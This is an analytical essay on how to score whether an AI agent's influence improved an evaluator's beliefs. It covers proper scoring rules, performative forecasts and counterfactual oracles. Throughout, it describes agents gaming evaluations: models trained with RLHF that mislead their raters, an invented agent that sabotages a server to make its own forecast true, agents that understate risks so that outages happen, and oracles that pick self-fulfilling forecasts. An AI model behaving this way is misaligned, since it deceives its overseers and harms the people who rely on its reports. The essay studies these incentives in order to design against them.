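# Choosing the reference world for judging whether influence improved accuracy

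## What does it mean to say that an agent made someone's beliefs more accurate?

A reference world is the world whose facts decide whether a belief is accurate. Most beliefs don't need the term because there is only one candidate. For example, a person who thinks it rained in Lisbon yesterday is right if it did. The term becomes useful when someone influences both a belief and the thing the belief is about. Suppose an engineer persuades the operator of a dam that it will overflow at the weekend, so the operator opens the gates and it doesn't overflow. The engineer made the operator's beliefs more accurate if we judge them by what would have happened had the engineer kept quiet, but not if we judge them by what actually happened.

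The same puzzle arises for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, such as sending messages, editing files or running code. During training and supervision, an evaluator (a person or program) judges the agent's work, and that judgment decides the agent's reward or approval. The agent can earn a better judgment by doing better work or by changing the evaluator's mind about the work. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists the second route as feedback tampering, which means influencing the users whose ratings train the agent's reward.

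Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives an agent a reason to take that route. Developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate the raters, and then adjust the first model until the reward model scores it highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied a standard version of this procedure to two small language models, without instructing them to mislead anyone. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but hardly changed the correctness of the models' work. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to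 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

Later evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), in which researchers gave versions of models from the o3 line opposite beliefs about their grader. One version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and the other believed the reverse. A version from early in training broke promises and falsified logs at much the same rate under either belief. In a version from late in training, the rate depended far more on the belief. This suggests that training can make an agent's honesty depend on what it thinks the evaluator rewards, though it doesn't show an agent influencing its evaluator's beliefs.

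A developer who penalised all influence would lose much of what makes an agent useful, since a good report ought to change its reader's mind. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, that a model rewarded for keeping users' views the same might prevent people from changing their minds even when they want to. A test of honest influence therefore has to distinguish good influence from bad. Persuasiveness is a poor guide, because in the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the factors that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

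Much of the literature classifies influence by its process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion by honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. To apply such a definition, someone has to inspect the exchange and judge how it worked. We consider the alternative of judging influence by its result, so that influence is honest if it leaves the person's beliefs more accurate. Influence can pass this test through a bad process, as when a faulty argument leads someone to a true conclusion. The test's advantage is that anyone who knows the beliefs and the facts can compute it.

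*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this kind, called belief misalignment. In one of the paper's tasks, a seller tries to bring a buyer to a house showing. The true state of the house is a list of features, each present or absent. A language model estimates the buyer's belief about each feature before the seller speaks and at the end of the dialogue. Belief misalignment is the buyer's total distance from the truth at the end, minus the distance at the start, divided by the number of things the seller said. Across 60 dialogues from four tasks, it had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, higher than the four other measures tested. One of those, with a correlation of 0.74, measured how far the listener's beliefs had moved, whether towards the truth or away from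 it.

### Scoring a belief

We can make "more accurate" precise by treating a belief as a probability. The usual score is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower loss means a more accurate belief. Someone who says 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

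The reason for squaring is less obvious than it looks. Suppose an event has chance q and a forecaster says p. The expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance is q therefore does best to report q, and a scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts that Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

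Plausible scoring methods often fail this condition. Wen and colleagues paid people who evaluated programs $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence, $2 for either "unsure" or a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence. An evaluator with no idea whether the program works would earn an average of $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn that the stated confidences are not true probabilities.

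Plain distance, which Abdulhai and colleagues use in place of squared distance, is not a proper scoring rule either. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and an agent moves someone's belief in it from 0.7, which is exactly right, to complete certainty. Expected distance from the outcome falls from 0.42 to 0.30, which counts as an improvement, but expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.30. This flaw matters when the claim concerns an uncertain future. It matters little for the features of a house, because each is either present or absent, and both measures shrink as the buyer's belief approaches the truth.

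Proper scoring rules reward honesty provided that the report cannot affect the outcome. That condition fails for an agent that acts on the world as well as on its evaluator. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the report can affect the outcome.

### Two standards and the gap between them

An agent can change a belief, the fact the belief is about, or both. The belief shift is the change that the agent's influence produces in the probability the evaluator assigns to a claim. The outcome shift is the change that the agent's action produces in that claim's truth or its chance of being true.

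Let the evaluator's probability go from p₀ to p₁, and let y be the outcome. The improvement in accuracy is the old loss minus the new one:

improvement = (p₀ − y)² − (p₁ − y)².

A positive number means that the belief ended closer to the facts. Multiplying out the squares, the y² terms cancel and the rest factorises:

improvement = 2(p₁ − p₀) × (y − (p₀ + p₁)/2).

So far y is ambiguous. Under the actual-outcome standard, y is what happened after the agent acted. Under the no-action standard, y is what would have happened had the agent not acted, a phrase with several possible meanings. Write y_A for the first and y_N for the second. Since y enters the factorised formula only once, subtracting one version from the other leaves

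actual-outcome improvement − no-action improvement = 2 × (p₁ − p₀) × (y_A − y_N),

or twice the belief shift times the outcome shift.

If the agent doesn't alter the fact, the outcome shift is zero and the two standards give the same result, however far the belief moved. Most existing measurements are of this kind. In the house-showing task, the seller's statements don't change the house, and in the reading task of Wen and colleagues, the passage determines the right answer regardless of the model's arguments, so neither experiment required choosing a reference world. When the agent does alter the fact, the sign of the product of the belief shift and the outcome shift gives the direction of the gap. An agent that raises a belief looks better by the actual outcome if it also makes the belief truer, and better by the no-action standard if it makes the belief less true, as a successful warning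 does.

The factorised formula also gives a midpoint rule. When the evaluator's probability rises, the first factor is positive, so accuracy improves only if y is above the midpoint between the old and new probabilities. If the event has a chance but no settled outcome yet, the expected improvement has the same form, with the chance in place of y. An upward shift therefore counts as an improvement only if the event's chance in the reference world is above (p₀ + p₁)/2, and a downward shift only if it is below.

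Suppose an evaluator raises her estimate from 0.3 to 0.9. Her expected accuracy improves only if the chance in the reference world is above the midpoint, 0.6. If the chance is 0.55, she has moved in the right direction but overshot, and her expected improvement is −0.06. A small change in the chance can also reverse the verdict. If the agent's own action raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected improvement is +0.12 by the actual-outcome standard and −0.12 by the no-action standard.

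Three invented basic cases with settled outcomes use the same two probabilities. In each, an agent looks after a company's computers, and the evaluator is the manager who approves its work. Her probability for the claim rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If the claim is true in the reference world, her loss falls from 0.49 to 0.01, an improvement of 0.48. If it is false, her loss rises from 0.09 to 0.81, an improvement of −0.72.

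In the first case, the agent only shows someone evidence. The claim is that last night's backup finished, and the agent shows her the log. The backup had finished whether or not she saw it.

In the second, the agent makes a false claim true. It tells her that a backup will exist by Friday morning and then makes one, which nobody would otherwise have done.

In the third, the agent's warning leads the manager to prevent an outage. The claim is that the customer database will go down this week. The agent shows her a rising count of disk errors, she orders a new disk, and the database stays up. Without the warning, it would have gone down.

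| Case | Claim, with the agent | Claim, without the agent | Actual-outcome standard | No-action standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows evidence | true | true | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Makes the claim true | true | false | +0.48 | −0.72 |
| Warns, disaster averted | false | true | −0.72 | +0.48 |

In the last two rows, the verdicts differ by 1.20, which is 2 × 0.6 × 1, as the formula requires. Each column contains a verdict that looks wrong. Judged by the actual outcome, a warning that saved the database made the manager's beliefs less accurate, while judged by the no-action standard, an agent that promised a backup and delivered it misled her. A further problem is what an agent would learn to do if its reward followed either column.

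Both results are specific to Brier loss; other proper scoring rules put the threshold elsewhere and measure the gap differently. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on a theorem that ties every proper scoring rule to a convex function G, one whose slope never falls as the probability rises. For a yes-or-no claim, this makes the gap between the two standards equal to the slope of G at p₁ minus its slope at p₀, times the outcome shift. For Brier loss the slope is 2p − 1, which gives the factor of two. For the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the slope is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The threshold for a move from 0.3 to 0.9 is then about 0.64. If the event's chance is 0.62, the move is a slight improvement by Brier loss and a slight deterioration by the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out more generally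 that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For every proper rule, though, the gap is zero when the outcome shift is zero.

### More accurate than which belief?

So far, p₀ has been what the evaluator believed before the agent influenced her. It could instead be what she would have believed by now without the agent, since people keep learning when nobody is advising them. Suppose the manager would have found the backup log on her own and reached 0.95. Measured against her earlier 0.3, the agent's influence improved her accuracy by 0.48. Measured against 0.95, it reduced her accuracy by 0.0075, because the 0.9 she reached with the agent is slightly further from the truth.

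The choice of comparison belief is separate from the choice of reference world. The comparison belief determines which two probabilities to compare, and the reference world determines which facts to compare them with, so there are four combinations. The difference formula holds for either comparison belief as long as the same one appears on both sides. Strictly, the belief shift that the agent produced starts from the belief she would have had without the agent. Her earlier belief can be used instead only if nothing else would have changed her mind.

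Abdulhai and colleagues compare a person's belief after a conversation with the belief they held before it. A randomised experiment can estimate the other baseline, what people would have believed without the conversation, at least on average. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) recorded the views of 4,088 Americans on policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six language models. Three quarters of them discussed the policies, and a control group chatted about travel. The spread of opinion grew after the policy conversations. The growth was statistically significant when the researchers compared each question's spread before and after, but not when they compared it with the control group (p = 0.07). A p-value that close to the usual cut-off doesn't show that the conversations had no effect, but the before-and-after figures alone would suggest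 a firmer conclusion than the experiment supports. Policy opinions have no Brier loss, since no outcome settles them, but the problem of choosing a baseline is the same.

Comparing with the belief she would have had without the agent opens up another way of scoring. Both standards so far hold the world fixed and score two beliefs against it. Own-world scoring scores each belief in the world where the evaluator would hold it: the belief she has with the agent against what happens with the agent, and the belief she would have had without the agent against what would have happened without it. Writing p_A and p_N for those two beliefs,

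own-world improvement = (p_N − y_N)² − (p_A − y_A)².

Oesterheld and colleagues similarly score each forecast against the world it would help to produce. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after reading the prediction. Such a prediction is called performative because it changes the chance of the event it predicts.

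If the manager's probability would have stayed at 0.3 without the agent, own-world scoring gives +0.48 when the agent only shows her evidence. It gives +0.08 when the agent promises a backup and makes one, because her low probability would have been nearly right in a world without the backup. It gives −0.32 for the averted outage.

Own-world scoring can also show an improvement when no belief has changed. Suppose the manager was already 90% sure that the backup existed when it did not, and the agent then made one without telling her. Her belief stays at 90%, so the actual-outcome and no-action standards both give zero, but own-world scoring gives 0.81 − 0.01, or +0.80.

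## What goes wrong if accuracy is measured against what actually happened?

The actual-outcome standard needs only a record of what happened, while the no-action standard and own-world scoring both need a fact about a world that nobody can observe. On Friday the manager checks whether the backup exists and compares the answer with the probability she held on Monday. Anyone can then verify her score. Under this standard, an agent can't excuse a bad forecast by claiming that it would have come true in other circumstances.

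The evaluator also has to act in the world that the agent helped to produce. If the manager is about to promise a customer a delivery on Thursday, she needs to know the chance that the database will be up that day, given everything the agent has done and will do. Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar reason for treating a report as honest when it matches the chance that results from it. If the real chance could be far from the reported one, nobody could draw a useful conclusion from the report.

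Forecasters can meet this standard even when their forecasts affect what happens, at least for one common meaning of "accurate", which is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning procedure can find calibrated forecasts however people react to them, as long as the forecaster may pick at random among several forecasting rules. For this meaning of accuracy, the result refutes the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people's reactions could make them false.

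### Claims that the agent makes true

Suppose the agent tells the manager that an old server will fail this month, then overloads the server until it does. If her probability of a failure rises from 0.3 to 0.9, her accuracy improves by 0.48, the same as with the promised backup. The actual-outcome standard depends only on her beliefs and the outcome, so sabotage gets the same score as a kept promise.

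Most definitions of deception don't cover the saboteur, because they require a false belief and the manager's belief that the server will fail is true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) requires a false belief but not intention. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a definition by Park and colleagues, who also require false beliefs and describe deception as systematically producing them for some purpose other than truth.

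Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors define deception more exactly in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, saying that agent S deceives agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it. They define belief by behaviour. T believes a claim if T acts as though T had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false.

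Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to two small games. In one, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack only a weak player. A weak player defends its position to look strong, and the opponent doesn't attack because it wrongly believes the player is strong. Chance determines the player's strength before anyone moves. The players can't change the disputed fact in the other game either, so neither game tests what the definition implies when an agent can change the fact.

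The choice of reference world matters in the server example. In these models, a claim is true or false given the chance events and the policies that the agents actually follow, which amounts to the actual-outcome standard. The saboteur therefore hasn't deceived the manager about the server's failure, since her belief is true and the saboteur shares it. But it has probably deceived her about whether it left the server alone. She believes that it did, she would act differently if she knew otherwise, and the saboteur knows that her belief is false. If the saboteur meant to influence her decision, all three conditions for deception hold for that claim.

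The definition can therefore catch the sabotage only if somebody thinks to ask about it. The checking procedure that Sahbane and colleagues use in training takes the claim as an input. The agent might also make no false statement for its evaluator to check. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that Ward's definition does not require lying, and they report that a deceptive game character relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time. The saboteur could likewise show the manager an accurate log of the server's rising load.

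If an agent announced that it would destroy the server and then did so, it would deceive nobody. That seems the right result for a definition of deception. But it also means that a test of honest influence based on true beliefs does not protect against an agent that makes its claims true by doing damage.

### Reports that change the chance of an event

An agent can make a claim truer just by forecasting it, because a forecast changes what people do. Oesterheld and colleagues model this influence as a function f. If a forecaster reports a probability p, people react, and the event then has probability f(p). The forecaster knows f, but the person who chose the scoring rule does not. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous. There is exactly one if any change in p changes f(p) by at most a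 fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change.

The expected Brier loss has the same form as before, with f(p) in place of a chance that the forecaster could not affect:

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how wrong the report is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. The forecaster can now change the second term. That term is largest when the event's chance is one half and zero when the event is certain or impossible, so the forecaster gains by pushing the chance away from one half.

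Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecast gives a probability p that a project will be cancelled. A higher forecast leads more staff to leave, which makes cancellation more likely, so the actual probability of cancellation is f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p. The fixed point is 0.4.

| Report | Resulting chance | Loss from being wrong | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
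| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

A report of 0.2 scores best, but it understates the resulting chance by 12 percentage points. Even saying with certainty that nobody will cancel the project scores as well as the honest forecast.

The reason is general. Close to a fixed point, the loss from being wrong grows with the square of the misreport, so a small misreport costs almost nothing. The loss from uncertainty changes in direct proportion. If the forecaster shades its report from 0.40 to 0.39, being wrong costs it about 0.00004 and the reduced uncertainty gains it about 0.0008. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the condition for a best-scoring report between 0 and 1:

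p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p), the slope of f, is the strength of the report's influence. The error disappears only if the report has no influence at that point or is exactly one half.

Other scoring rules have the same problem as Brier loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every scoring rule that makes honesty the only best policy in a fixed world, there are cases with a single fixed point where some other report scores better. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring report has probability zero of being a fixed point, excluding reports that give some outcome a probability of 0.

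Limiting the influence limits the error. In general, the error is at most the slope of f times the slope of G, divided by the curvature of G, where G is the convex function that defines the scoring rule. For Brier loss and a yes-or-no event, the error is at most half the slope of f. If moving the report from 0 to 1 raised the chance by only 10 percentage points, at a constant rate, the best-scoring report would be off by at most 5 points. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 2.2 points.

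In the researchers' simulations with two outcomes and a linear f, the largest errors matched the Brier bound for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear functions and obtained results for 948. The average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the best-scoring report and the resulting chances was 0.100, and a quarter of the distances were above 0.138. The distance had a correlation of 0.31 with the strength of the influence and 0.41 with how far the fixed point lay from an even spread over the five outcomes. We can learn little from random functions about how real people react to forecasts, so I would take these numbers as evidence that large errors can occur without contrived cases, not as an estimate of their size in practice.

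For a yes-or-no event, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the error as small as desired with an exponential scoring rule, whose slope is small relative to its curvature. But the stakes then vary enormously between probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that a human forecaster might stand to earn millions of dollars near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that every rule with a small enough error has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

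With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule works for every f of limited slope. A yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, but a forecast over three outcomes can also move sideways, to a different set of probabilities that would earn the same expected score if both were honest. For some f, this sideways move shifts the real chances towards a more predictable mix, so the forecaster gains by misreporting. When the influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is still at least proportional to the strength of that influence.

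The results above assume that the agent is rewarded for the accuracy of the final belief. If it is instead rewarded for the improvement over the evaluator's earlier belief p₀, and she adopts whatever it reports, the condition becomes p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − p₀). The agent now exaggerates in whichever direction it is moving her belief. If the manager in the cancellation example started at 0.3, the best report is 0.6, which produces a chance of 0.48 and an expected improvement of 0.018. The honest report of 0.4 would give an expected improvement of 0.010. Rewarding improvement therefore changes the direction of the misreport but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport.

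### Choosing among fixed points

Suppose a developer somehow confined the agent to fixed points. Its forecasts would then be honest, but there may be several honest forecasts to choose from. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper's AI can correctly announce any of the three. At a fixed point the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), so the losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An AI that minimises its loss will avoid 0.6, and it has no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably collapse. Other proper scoring rules can break the tie in either direction. Under any rule that makes honesty the only best policy in a fixed world, though, the best-scoring fixed point is always one of the extremes.

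The problem gets worse if forecasts don't have to be fixed points, because a forecaster who aims only for a low Brier loss would then announce that a run is certain. By the same formula, that forecast leads to a 94.6% chance of a run and an expected loss of 0.054. The best reassuring forecast, about 0.03, leads to a chance of about 8% and an expected loss of 0.078.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes raise the same problem for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. When a trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise or fall, people buy or sell accordingly and make the prediction come true. An oracle optimizing for accuracy could therefore pick whichever self-fulfilling forecast leaves the least uncertainty. Rubi and Johannes add that life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or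 controlled by a hostile AI. That conclusion requires a system with vast influence, far more than a newspaper forecast has, but the incentive to choose predictable outcomes doesn't.

Own-world scoring has the same defect. The agent can't change the loss the evaluator would have had without it, so it scores best by minimising her final loss, which is the problem Oesterheld and colleagues analyse. Suppose a server has an even chance of being up on Friday, and the manager knows this. The agent can spend the week making the server reliable, or it can switch the server off and tell her. Either way, her expected loss falls from 0.25 to zero, but switching the server off is less work.

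The actual-outcome standard can create an even stranger incentive when an agent is rewarded for improving its evaluator's accuracy. The agent gets the most reward by doing whatever the evaluator least expected and then telling her about it. If the agent changes an event's chance and honestly reports the new chance, the expected improvement is the squared difference between her old belief and the new chance. Suppose the evaluator is a manager who correctly believes that the server has a 90% chance of being up. Her accuracy improves by 0.01 if the agent makes sure the server is up and tells her, but by 0.81 if it switches the server off and tells her. Own-world scoring gives 0.09 in both cases.

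### Warnings that work

A successful warning has the opposite problem, as in the case of the averted outage, which scored −0.72. A reward based on that score would train an agent to warn less, though the exact effect depends on how readily the evaluator acts.

Suppose a new disk would prevent an otherwise certain outage, but the manager orders one only if she thinks the chance of an outage is at least 0.7. If the agent reports 0.9, she orders the disk, the database stays up, and the loss is 0.81. A report of 0.7 also makes her order it, with a loss of 0.49. If the agent reports 0.69, she does nothing, the database goes down, and the loss is about 0.10. The agent therefore scores best by reporting the highest probability that won't prompt her to prevent the outage. If her threshold were 0.4, the agent would score best by reporting exactly 0.4, which would prompt her to order the disk but heavily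 understate the risk of going without it.

Because f jumps at the threshold, it has no fixed point, and every forecast is wrong whether or not it is high enough to prompt action. Perdomo's result covers such jumps, and the example shows how little calibration guarantees. An agent could say 0.69 in about 70% of weeks like this one and 0.7 in the rest, and the database would go down in about 70% of all those weeks. An evaluator who grouped the forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points would find excellent calibration, although the agent could have prevented every outage with a plain warning.

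Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every test of calibration in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Its loss can even match that of the worst forecaster in a comparison group, when we judge each forecaster in the world its own forecasts produce. Someone who looks only at the resulting data might think the forecaster was predicting well and influencing nothing.

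Perdomo responds that forecasters can do better by steering events, and that what we reward should reflect the wider goals of prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues treat any incentive other than honest prediction as a problem. I think they disagree mostly because they have different cases in mind. Perdomo writes about fields such as health and education, where people make predictions in order to act on them. Oesterheld and colleagues are concerned with powerful AI systems, and steering is much less attractive when nobody has checked which outcomes the system would steer toward.

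### Does the agent need to have learned this?

A natural reply is that an agent has no incentive to exploit its influence unless training gave it one. If developers train a forecaster on old records, its forecasts can't have affected the answers, so it can lower its loss only by predicting better.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the reply can hold even when forecasts affect outcomes, depending on how the training procedure assigns credit. Suppose that after each forecast the developer adjusts the forecaster towards what happened, treating the outcome as given. In the cancellation example, a forecaster that starts at 0.9 produces a chance of 0.6. If it then reports 0.6, the chance falls to 0.48. Reporting 0.48 lowers the chance to 0.432, and the reports eventually settle at the honest 0.4. The forecaster never gains from making the event more predictable. Several standard learning methods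 behave this way under suitable conditions. Scoring a forecaster against competing predictors can have a similar effect.

Even so, honest forecasts can have bad consequences. With the bank-run function, the same training procedure moves a forecaster that starts at 0.55 down to 0.1 and one that starts at 0.65 up to 0.9. Neither forecaster is trying to cause a run, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on where training began.

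The reply is also weaker for agents than for pure forecasters. Reinforcement learning commonly makes outputs more likely when they earned high rewards, however they earned them. If the reward depends on what later happened, training reinforces forecasts that scored better by changing the outcome as well as those that were well informed. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such methods lead back to the best-scoring report instead of the fixed point. A developer can also accidentally restore the incentive by trying many training set-ups and keeping the one with the best total score.

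With a forecaster trained only on old records, the worry is what it has learned to do in new situations. Rubi and Johannes describe two policies this training could produce. One predicts what will really happen, including the effects of the forecast, and so may come to choose forecasts for their effects. The other ignores any connection between its forecast and the world. They consider the second ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely. They are more hopeful that a forecaster will treat each prediction in isolation and not use one to make later ones easier, but it could still choose among fixed points.

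I find this worry less pressing than the one about reinforcement learning, because a model would have to work out an opportunity that its training never rewarded. But a capable model could do so, and the developer's usual check on old records wouldn't reveal it. No forecast had any effect on those records, so both policies make the same predictions and get the same score.

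## What goes wrong if accuracy is measured against the world in which the agent had not acted?

The main attraction of the no-action standard is that an agent can't improve its score by changing the actual world, because the score doesn't depend on it. Suppose an event would have had chance q without the agent. If the evaluator's belief moves from p₀ to p₁, her expected improvement is (p₀ − q)² − (p₁ − q)². The agent can influence only p₁, so it scores best by bringing her final belief to q.

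Measuring accuracy against the no-action world removes several bad incentives of the actual-outcome standard. Under the actual-outcome standard, an agent gains 0.81 by switching off a server that the manager rightly gave a 90% chance of being up, and then telling her it is down. Under the no-action standard it loses 0.81, because the server would have kept that 90% chance without the agent's action. Warnings also score better. If an outage is certain unless the manager orders a new disk, the agent scores best by reporting that the outage is certain, and it loses nothing when she prevents it.

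Nobody can observe the world in which the agent did nothing. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way around this for oracles, called the counterfactual oracle. Operators sometimes discard an answer unread, and the oracle is rewarded only for those answers.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set out the procedure for a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months:

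1. The oracle produces an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then does anyone read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automated system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

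Write ε for the probability of erasure and S for the scoring rule. The oracle's expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erased].

Nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer can't affect F in the scored cases, and E[F | erased, o] = E[F | erased] for every o. This restores the condition that proper scoring rules require, so the oracle does best by answering E[F | erased], the value it expects if nobody reads its answer.

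The draw has to be unpredictable. Otherwise, the oracle could answer carefully only when it expected to be scored. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes erasure as choosing training cases at random after the system has answered. The design doesn't need a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019), the oracle predicts the next observation in a sequence, on the assumption that the sequence now contains a message announcing an erasure.

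Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the original version on 26 simulated companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. If nobody saw the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read.

Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 without a forecast. The trained oracle outputs 6, people react to that forecast, and the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct after publication, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Anyone who took the oracle's outputs as forecasts of actual profit would have underestimated it by 23% for every profitable company, even though the oracle had learned its task perfectly.

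### The price of erasure

The oracle learns only when operators erase its answer, which leaves users without one. If operators erase one answer in 100, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 outcomes. Erasing answers more often would speed up learning but leave more questions unanswered.

Rare events make this much worse. Suppose a certain kind of outage would strike a database in one week out of 1,000, and the oracle makes a forecast every week. An erased forecast would coincide with an outage about once in 100,000 weeks, or nearly 2,000 years. An operator with 1,000 similar databases could expect one such case about every two years, but pooling the cases would help only if the databases are alike enough for the oracle to learn about one from another.

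Erasing a warning also lets the disaster happen. If the oracle foresees an outage and the draw erases its answer, nobody orders the disk and the database goes down. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the prediction to stop it from coming true. It therefore moves the erasures into the planning world, the model the system uses to work out its answer, so users lose no answers. But the system's accuracy then depends on how well that model represents people who haven't read the answer, and there are no real erasures to check it against.

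Users also have to restrict what they ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the automated system can read the result. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, suggests a way to ask about funding. Funders commit to choosing two teams at random if they don't see the oracle's answer, paying both for a year and comparing their work. They can then ask which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. The commitment has to be real, so after an erasure they might have to spend a year funding teams they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

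The burden is smaller for many ordinary tasks. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that much the same analysis applies to the supervised learning systems that people are likely to build, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. These developers already pay for labels. Erasure adds to the burden only where reading the model's answer would change the outcome, so they don't need to hide the answer when the right label doesn't depend on it, as with the contents of a photograph.

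### Putting the erasure in the question

A system that can reason about hypothetical situations might not need real erasures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. Users could ask it how likely an event is assuming its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes the output immediately, even if that assumption is false.

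The hypothetical premise has to be consistent with the system's data, as Bengio and colleagues warn. The probability of an event given a premise is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of the premise. If the data rule out the premise, both probabilities are zero, so the ratio is undefined and every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. A hidden goal-directed process could then choose answers that steer events, which the hypothetical question was meant to prevent.

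For example, suppose the system's data include the manager's reply to Monday's report. The premise that nobody read that report contradicts the data, but the premise that nobody will read next Monday's report is consistent with them, however unlikely it is. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises. The more evidence a system has that people read its answers, the less probable it is that nobody will read the next one, so a strict threshold could exclude the questions that the method was designed for.

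They also suggest running a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy has to predict what happens when people read the answer, so the proposal still needs forecasts about the actual world, though it keeps them separate from the answer.

### The reader has already read the answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once someone reads the answer, the premise that nobody read it is false. The reader also knew when she asked that she would read it. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes the wrong world. Armstrong had conceded something close to this in *Contest*, writing that the answer may concern "another world, that we don't inhabit".

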